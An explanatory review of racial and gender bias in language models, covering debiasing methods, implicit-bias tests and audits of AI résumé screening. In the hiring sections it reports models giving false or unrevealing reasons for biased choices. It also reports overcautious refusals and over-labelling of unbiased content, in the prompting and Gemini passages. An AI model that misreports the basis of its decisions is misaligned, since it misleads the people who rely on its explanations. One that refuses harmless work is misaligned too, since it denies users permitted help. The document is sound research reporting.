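Erasing an attribute that a decision depends on can do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) compared two models that predicted the ten-year risk of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults, one with race included and one without. A recorded family history of the disease was associated with 74 percent higher odds of cancer among white participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. This was probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete, which made a blank record weaker evidence of low risk for them.

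The model without race had to treat family history the same way for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66.1 percent of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, compared with 74.4 percent when the model included race. The two models were about equally accurate overall. Erasing race from a network's activations could cause the same problem, because later layers could no longer treat incomplete records differently by race.

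Race sometimes only stands in for something doctors can measure directly. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The old version gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than white women. In 2021 a new version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well.

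In a language model, useful and harmful associations can share an internal feature. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the words "African American" and to some conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

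When the researchers asked the model to invent cases of cocaine abuse, 88 percent of the patients were Black. Switching the feature off reduced this to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent. The method worked less well on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes. Ahsan and Wallace wanted to stop the model from relying on race where it was irrelevant. They did not try to remove race completely, because a model might then ignore medically relevant differences. Someone must therefore decide for each task whether race is relevant.

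## Training language models to give unbiased answers

Chatbot developers also try to train models to give less biased answers without first finding where a model stores information about race or sex. They do this in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text. Users usually can't repeat this training, but they can add instructions to the prompt, so researchers have compared post-training with prompting.

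### Examples, preferences and unlearning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark BiasFreeBench compares eight debiasing methods, give the example of a prompt about a physicist getting ready for work, which the model learns to continue with a sentence about a young woman. Training on this example makes that sentence more likely but doesn't show the model which continuations to avoid.

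Preference training adds a rejected answer, such as a sentence that describes the physicist as an older white man. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

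The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β sets how strongly the change counts. Suppose the original model gives the stereotypical sentence a probability of 0.06 and the preferred one 0.03. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training brings both probabilities to 0.04, the loss falls to 0.41. If training continues until the preferred sentence has 0.08 and the stereotypical one 0.02, the loss falls to 0.12. Because the loss can keep falling after the two probabilities are equal, training can replace one skew with the opposite one.

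Liu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B and measured its bias with StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes. The score kept falling as training went on, and it dropped below 50 unless the settings were chosen carefully. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences rarely pushed the score below 50 but removed less bias.

Unlearning makes unwanted text less likely. Developers also use it to remove private or copyrighted material, but bias needs a subtler change. A model should still be able to write about a female nurse. It should only stop assuming that a nurse is female. Liu and colleagues' method, BiasUnlearn, therefore does four things:

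1. It lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences, relative to the original model.
2. It raises the probability of their anti-stereotypical counterparts.
3. It penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text.
4. It swaps the two sets of sentences for a type of bias when the StereoSet score for that type drops below 50.

BiasUnlearn moved Llama 3 8B's overall StereoSet score from 67.7 to 51.7 and Mistral 7B's from 65.2 to 49.9. Their scores for basic language ability fell by at most 1.4 points. The improvement carried over to CrowS-Pairs, where Llama's gender score moved from 60.3 to 49.6, compared with 40.1 after training on anti-stereotypical sentences alone. Leaving out the second step lowered the language score of a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, from 93 to 58.

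A cruder method, the task vector, subtracts bias from the weights. The developer trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, measures how each weight changed, and moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − (θ_biased − θ)

### Bias from raters and reward models

Preference training can pass on the raters' bias. Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and choose the standard version 70 percent of the time. By the formula above, the reward model will learn to score that version about 0.85 higher. Training then moves the language model away from African American English, even if no rater meant to penalise it. As with the mislabelled tweets, more judgements from the same raters won't correct this.

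Reward models react to dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes cases in which a reward model reversed its choice between two answers after a translation into African American Language. For example, the translation changed "It goes against my values" to "It go against ma values". Many of the new choices went against basic aims of reward models, such as avoiding harm. Part of the reason may be that the dialect is rare in the public preference datasets.

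The direction of the bias varies. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward scores for matched texts in the two varieties and found that most reward models scored one variety higher overall, but all of them scored standard English higher on some topics and the dialect higher on others. For a Llama 8B reward model from the research institute AI2, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of standard English before instruction tuning and 0.19 in favour of the dialect afterwards. Dialect words scored higher than standard ones when they stood alone, so the bias doesn't simply come from low scores for dialect words. A developer therefore can't correct the problem by adding a fixed bonus for dialect.

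### Eight methods compared

Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of training and four kinds of prompting. In the prompts, they warned the model about a type of bias, asked it to recheck its first answer, asked it to rewrite the user's question to remove bias before answering, or asked it to reason step by step while avoiding bias. The training methods included Safe RLHF, which uses one network to reward helpfulness and another to penalise harm.

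Four of the seven models were tested with all eight methods. The table shows their average share of unbiased answers on ambiguous BBQ questions and on FairMT-Bench's longer conversations.

| Method | BBQ | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58% | 69% |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 66% | 91% |
| Prompt: recheck the answer | 75% | 87% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question | 88% | 76% |
| Prompt: step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 95% |
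| Supervised fine-tuning | 56% | 74% |
| DPO | 62% | 74% |
| Task vector | 83% | 74% |
| Safe RLHF | 44% | 60% |

The task vector did well on BBQ but damaged the models' other abilities. On COPA, a test that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 94 to 60 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. DPO and supervised fine-tuning changed such scores by 2 points at most. Safe RLHF often made bias worse. The models answered "unknown" less often after this training, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its reward for helpfulness made them more decisive.

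The comparison favours prompting, which looks much better than training here. All of these models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of a little extra training, not of post-training as a whole. The extra fine-tuning and DPO also used StereoSet, whose sentences look quite different from the test questions. Xu and colleagues used only BBQ questions that don't give enough information to settle the answer, so a model that always avoided answering would get a perfect score.

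In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that models often gave evasive answers that ignored the point of the question. Llama 2 7B Chat was accurate at identifying bias on BBQ, but it also labelled more than 90 percent of unbiased content as biased. An instruction to avoid bias may therefore make a model treat all content as potentially biased, so developers testing such an instruction should include questions that have a definite answer.

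### Bias that direct questions miss

Post-trained models usually reject a stereotype when someone asks about it openly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for less obvious bias with a test adapted from psychology. Their prompt lists words about careers and families in random order and asks the model to write a name, such as Ben or Julia, after each one. The score is

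share of career words with the male name + share of family words with the female name − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. If a model gives Ben 7 of 8 career words and Julia 6 of 8 family words, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

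Dialect provides a more natural test of bias. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models the same content in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Models trained on human feedback described Black people favourably when asked directly, but still made these judgements from dialect. The findings on reward models in *The Dialect Tax* only partly support this result, because the dialect those models preferred depended on the topic.

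None of these tests shows whether post-training leaves implicit bias in place or increases it. To find out, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. In explicit prompts, they asked how much the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant traits, or phrases about guilt and innocence. Ideally, a model would agree with almost none of the explicit statements and pair the words at random, giving black the negative word half the time.

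| Prompt | Biased answers, base model | Biased answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit, with "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers' explanation is that, unless the prompt is clearly about race, the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours and fails to activate what it learned about avoiding racism. In support of this, adding a word that marked black and white as colours left the figure almost unchanged, at 93.6 percent. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5 percent, meaning the model gave the negative words to the white-associated names more often.

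They then copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a question about whether an unnamed term refers to race or color. In the post-trained model, these activations made "color" more likely relative to "race", while activations from the names did the reverse. In the base model, the copied activations barely favoured either answer.

If the bias arises because the model fails to represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-pairing prompts. In the post-trained 8B model, biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race, which lowered biased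 pairings to 42.4 percent. When they fine-tuned only early layers, biased answers to explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. After fine-tuning of all layers, the model gave no clear answer to about 17 percent of questions, up from 0.7 percent.

The insertion experiment is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning examples included statements about unequal treatment at work and may have taught the model about fairness as well as the meaning of two words. The insertion removed a little over half of the excess above the 50 percent that random pairing would give, so blindness to race may be only part of the cause.

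The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than "post-training increases implicit racism". Sun and colleagues count pairing the colour black with unpleasant words as bias because a reader could plausibly take it as racial, but the pairing may reflect old metaphors about darkness. The result with names went the other way, and a résumé is much more likely to contain a name than the word "black" on its own.

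Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested seven recent models on seven tasks. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, they conclude that post-training suppresses stereotypes in obvious bias tests but leaves them in place elsewhere. Their averages don't fit this conclusion well. When models had to choose a person for a position or a resource, an obvious bias test, 98 percent of their answers were stereotypical. When they completed sentences, supposedly a subtler test, 82 percent were. In another obvious test, where models judged which of two sentences was more plausible, the average was only 54 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave stereotypical answers just 16 percent of the time. The results show that measured bias depends heavily on the task, but not that indirect tasks always reveal more of it.

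Their evidence of uneven refusals is stronger. In a fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 8.7 percent of prompts that linked a caste with a negative description such as "polluted", but 1.0 percent of those that used a positive one such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6 and 3.4 percent. When models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group in both cases. Training that penalises only insults therefore leaves positive stereotypes in place. Caste also had a higher average stereotype score than race (0.73 compared with 0.61), perhaps because developers have fewer tests for it.

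### Reasoning and self-correction

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reduce bias in word-association tests. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran Bai's test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without this reasoning.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
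|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they had to compare GPT-4.1 with o3, which may differ in other ways. They could also switch reasoning on and off in Gemini, but doing so made no significant difference. Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt and almost none on skin tone, where words like "dark" have many other meanings. This fits the explanation in *Aligned but Blind* that a model avoids a stereotype more reliably when the words clearly refer to people.

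Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning didn't weaken these associations, so it doesn't make a model ignore word statistics in general. It probably reduced social bias by letting the model apply values it learned in post-training, though the experiment couldn't test this directly.

A model's reasoning can also build on a stereotype. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, forced models to begin with a biased step, such as the claim that a man is the better candidate because chief executives need to be dominant. The models produced a word of doubt, such as "wait" or "but", in 12 to 33 percent of cases, but usually went on to justify the biased start. Without any forcing, Qwen3 8B made 89 errors on 1,000 BBQ questions, and its reasoning relied on a stereotype in 29 percent of those errors.

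Asking four ordinary models to correct themselves lowered their average scores across six fairness tests and two tests of general ability by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell from 70 to 50 percent. Xu and colleagues, however, had found that a similar request raised the same model's share of unbiased answers from 52 to 83 percent. The two teams used different prompts and measures, so a user can't assume that asking a model to check its answer for bias will help.

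Feng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3 8B to correct itself. They gave it examples of biased answers followed by corrected ones, then used preference training that penalised only the part of the reasoning after the stereotype appeared. In later rounds, the model generated its own training pairs. Its errors on the 1,000 BBQ questions fell from 89 to 26, and its average over the eight tests rose from 77.5 to 81.7. Asking the model to correct itself had lowered its score by 13.5 points before training, but now raised it by 0.4. Much of the training data came from BBQ, so part of the improvement on that test came from practice on similar questions. The score also rose from 52 to 66 on a test about credit decisions, which the training data didn't include.

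It is less clear whether word-association scores matter outside the test. Psychologists have argued for decades about what the human version measures, and many now think it captures patterns people absorb from their surroundings more than hidden personal attitudes. Bai and colleagues also asked models to choose between people, and reported that their word test predicted those choices better than older measures based on embeddings. But both tasks used short artificial prompts. Apsel and Jones warn that a reasoning model might score better on the word test and still be biased in other ways.

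### Side effects on other groups

Reducing one bias can increase another, because the model may represent related groups with some of the same weights. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models. Each experiment targeted bias about gender, race, religion or professions, and the researchers then measured all four. Their main score combines the StereoSet score (SS) with the language score (LMS), the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one:

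ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of the checks.

ICAT also falls when a model's language gets worse, so these figures don't mean that stereotypes increased in 31.5 percent of cases. The 2026 published version therefore describes the damage as a loss of both coherence and fairness. It also cautions that the religion scores are unstable. They rest on 78 items, so changing one answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

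Of the four methods, two edited activations, one edited weights and one added instructions to the prompt. None used preference training, and all the models were small. Xu and colleagues tested DPO, a form of preference training, and found that training on gender examples alone reduced other kinds of bias about as well as training on all kinds together. Because side effects can be good or bad, a developer who corrects gender bias should also measure the biases they didn't try to change.

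### Overcorrection

In the best-known case of overcorrection, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after it had produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Varied pictures are a reasonable answer to a request for "a doctor", but pictures of a particular army in 1943 should reflect who served in it.

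Language models can also treat groups alike when they shouldn't. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that some questions require different answers for different groups. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when such differences are relevant, and found that common debiasing methods can make models worse at recognising them. BBQ's ambiguous questions can't detect this failure, because the right answer to them always treats both people alike. A fair test therefore also needs questions where the groups should get different answers.

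### Later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own task, and any earlier debiasing may not carry over. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) reduced bias in language models before fine-tuning them to identify occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. This did little to reduce discrimination in the resulting classifiers. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the discrimination better than bias in the original model did. Changing how often groups and labels appeared together in that data didn't remove all of the discrimination, so some of the bias still came from the original model.

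Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained a debiasing correction on base models, then added the same weight changes to the instruction-tuned versions. Llama 3 8B's StereoSet score improved from 66.0 to 50.8 and Mistral 7B's from 65.2 to 53.6, with little effect on other tasks. They conclude that versions fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. But they added the correction after instruction tuning, so their experiment shows that it can be moved between versions but doesn't test whether it survives further training. Steed's team did test that, though on older models and with different methods. Anyone who fine-tunes a debiased model on, say, past hiring decisions should assume that the model can learn the bias in those decisions, and should test it again.

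### What developers report

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports on bias under three headings: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. It names no indirect test, such as one based on word association or dialect, under any of them.

Political even-handedness concerns viewpoints more than groups of people. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines it as treating opposing positions with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and describes training Claude to have character traits that support this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's own test that year gave scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A high score means that a model gives similar help to both sides of a political argument, but it isn't evidence of how the model would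 rate two applicants with different names.

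## Testing language models as job screeners

Researchers also use paired tests to find out how language models screen job applicants. Economists have long tested human employers this way, so researchers can borrow their method and compare the results for models with those for employers.

### The human baseline

In a correspondence experiment, economists send employers invented applications and count the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago. In the 2004 results, applications with distinctively white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

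In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a far larger experiment, in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. White names still had an advantage, which Gao and colleagues put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) cite a figure from the same experiment that amounts to about 9 percent fewer positive responses for Black applicants, and add that the discrimination was concentrated in a minority of the companies.

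Other experiments found much larger gaps. Wang and colleagues' main benchmark is a review of 169 experiments from several countries, where Black applicants got 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, disabled applicants got 41 percent fewer than applicants without a disability, and women got 4 percent more than men. So whether a model discriminates less than human recruiters depends partly on which recruiters it is compared with.

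### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters but sent the applications to language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model played a hiring manager, judged one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

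The oldest of the 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of those nine results lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

The 13 models tested for gender bias showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that significantly favoured men, and ten of the other twelve favoured women. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male names.

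| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

To rule out chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two members got different answers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black name did. If the name made no difference, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

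χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The four pairs for each advert are not independent, so the researchers also resampled whole adverts, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

The pairs with different answers also show that two models can be biased in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, and the gap implies that roughly 2,180 of these favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Gemma 4 31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs, with about 350 favoring the Black name and 190 the white one. The name changed Gemma's answer far less often than Llama's, but when it did, it favored the Black applicant more consistently.

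Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is a hypothesis, since they tested only finished models, not the same model before and after post-training. Their only model from the earlier generation, GPT-3.5-turbo, had also been through post-training, so its preference for white names doesn't show how models behave without post-training.

### The same models before and after post-training

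Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Each model chose one applicant from each of 70,800 pairs, which covered 177 occupations. The applicants had different qualifications, and text near the top of each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. A regression then separated the effect of each of these details from the effects of skills, education and experience.

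The regression gives log-odds, which are easier to read as shares. For example, a coefficient of 0.1265 for women means that the odds of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man are e^0.1265 = 1.135 to 1, so she is chosen about 53 times in 100. The shares below are calculated from the changes that Wang and colleagues report. With no preference, each share would be 50 percent.

| Choice between otherwise identical applicants | Base models | Post-trained models |
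|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen over a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black applicant chosen over a white one | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled applicant chosen over one without a disability | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The paper describes these changes as increases of 396, 413 and 152 percent. The percentages are so high because the base models had almost no preference. They also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and those weights rose by 235 to 352 percent in post-training. Post-training therefore made the models respond more strongly to nearly everything on the résumé. The preferences for women and Black applicants grew somewhat faster than the weight of qualifications, and the penalty for disability grew more slowly.

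Bone and colleagues found that post-training produced smaller shifts by race and gender than by age, but they signalled race and gender through names. Stating race explicitly may have a stronger effect.

The penalty for disabled applicants may come from gaps in the training examples. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3. Disability came up nearly as often (4.6 percent of examples) as gender (5.8 percent) or race (5.1 percent). But examples with arguments for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 percent rarer than for race. This is consistent with the penalty but doesn't prove that the gaps caused it, because nobody retrained the model on more balanced examples.

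### Realistic job details

An employer might try to prevent such gaps by instructing the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tested four versions of this instruction, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests that gave little information about the job, all four reduced the gaps in interview rates between Black and white applicants to nearly zero.

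The researchers then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral's 24-billion-weight model rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

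Meta's description mentions "people from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases, but the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details about General Motors and Palantir.

When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. This may be because a strict standard puts more applicants close to the cut-off, where a small preference can change the answer. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the strict prompt, so the researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

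The explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent group changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the group. A recruiter who reads the model's reasons would therefore see only plausible comments about experience and skills.

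Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Editing the models' internal representation of race reduced this preference, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though the models may also have responded to the colleges' prestige or region.

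That edit, which moves the race and gender components of a model's activations to a neutral midpoint, was the most reliable correction in the study. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions used in the edit came from artificial examples, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It generalized better than Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, which had failed when an applicant's profile was changed to a bulleted list.

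The edit slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The experiment covered only models with public weights. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally provide.

### Why embedding models favoured white men

An earlier audit, Wilson and Caliskan's (2024) *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite preference when it tested three models on nine occupations. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests for race and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. In the 27 tests for gender, they favoured men in 14 and women in 3, with no difference in the other 10.

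These figures count tests, so they don't show how large the preferences were. A model that selected white names slightly more often in every occupation would score 100 percent. The gaps could therefore be as small as those in Gao's audit, though in the other direction.

The models also did a different job. Gao's models answered a question about an applicant, whereas Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers. A screening tool can compare the list for a résumé, a, with the list for a job advert, b, and rank applicants by similarity:

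similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A name slightly changes the résumé's numbers. If white men's names tend to appear in the same kinds of text as the words in the advert, they can raise the similarity score. The model isn't asked whether to interview someone, so post-training on fair answers has little chance to affect the result. This probably explains the difference in direction, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of screening on the same résumés with the same underlying model.

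A difference in method can't explain every exception. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) with about 361,000 invented résumés. Leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that reports only one average for race and one for gender could miss this pattern.

### An average gap near zero

Averages can also hide differences between occupations. The journal PNAS published the study *Automating inequality?* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had each of six language models write 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, for a total of 35,280. They randomly assigned each applicant a gender in the prompt. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries.

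The average gap in scores between men and women was close to zero, but each group tended to score lower in occupations where most workers belong to the other. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School reports that scores differed by about 2.7 percent in the most segregated occupations. He also reports that in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

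An average across occupations can hide opposite biases. Suppose a tool invites 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women who apply for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each, it will invite 47.5 percent of each sex overall. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing each occupation separately. He also suggests that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed, although they can't explain why Wang and colleagues found a preference for women in every post-trained model across 177 occupations.

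Part of the difference arose before screening. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from a résumé's text with 81 percent accuracy. An applicant who uses a chatbot to write a résumé may therefore add proxies for gender that a screening tool can later use. Giving the model more details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the résumés it wrote, probably because it had less to invent.

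Instructions didn't correct the bias well here either. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. That increase is many times the original gap, so an employer can't use such an instruction to make a small correction.

### Choosing the better candidate

A screener can treat every group alike and still be bad at choosing people. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models could identify the better of two applicants. They took a résumé that met a job's requirements and made a second version by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, so that one applicant had everything the other had and more. Other pairs had the same qualifications in different words, and different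 signs of race and gender.

The models could also decline to choose, which was the right answer for equally qualified applicants. The table averages the results for résumés written by two models. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
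| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |

The low scores have different causes. Llama 3.3 70B rarely picked the worse applicant, and 94 percent of its errors were refusals to choose. Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse applicant in 65 percent of its errors, or roughly 18 percent of all unequal pairs. It also had the largest race gap in Gao's audit. Names may influence a weak screener more because it makes less use of the qualifications.

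However, models that were better at judging applicants didn't necessarily treat groups more equally. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, white men had the lowest selection rates overall. GPT-5 selected groups at almost equal rates, but Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap, even though it was the best at finding the stronger candidate. Models sometimes described two applicants as equal and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting.

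When one applicant was clearly better, the models overrated people from different groups at similar rates, so group membership worked mainly as a tie-breaker in this experiment. That could still affect many people, because popular jobs attract many applicants with nearly the same qualifications.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in everyday use. On real résumés from an online forum, the models chose the better applicant 9 percentage points less often on average. Also, an applicant with more of the listed qualifications won't necessarily do the job better.

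### Explaining the reversal

The preference for women and Black applicants in many recent audits could be an artefact of the tests, a deliberate policy or an overcorrection.

The design of a test affects the size of the gap. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs and found that both gender and the order of the CVs influenced the choice. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models preferred women when comparing two applicants but treated men and women almost equally when rating each applicant alone. But Gao and colleagues found that most recent models preferred women when judging applicants one at a time, so forced comparison can't fully explain the preference.

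The direction of the preference is unlikely to be just an artefact of the test, at least for race. Models might recognise the lists of Black and white names, which come from famous studies of discrimination that are probably in the training data, and respond by avoiding the discrimination those studies found. But then the preference should weaken as the test looks more like ordinary hiring, and Karvonen and Marks found that it grew. It also appeared when the test used colleges instead of names.

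A model that favours women when selecting candidates for interviews can still advise them to ask for less money than men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), language models advised job candidates on what salary to aim for. When the test stated the candidate's gender, they recommended $2,408 more on average for men. In a second test that used only names, all four models again recommended more for men.

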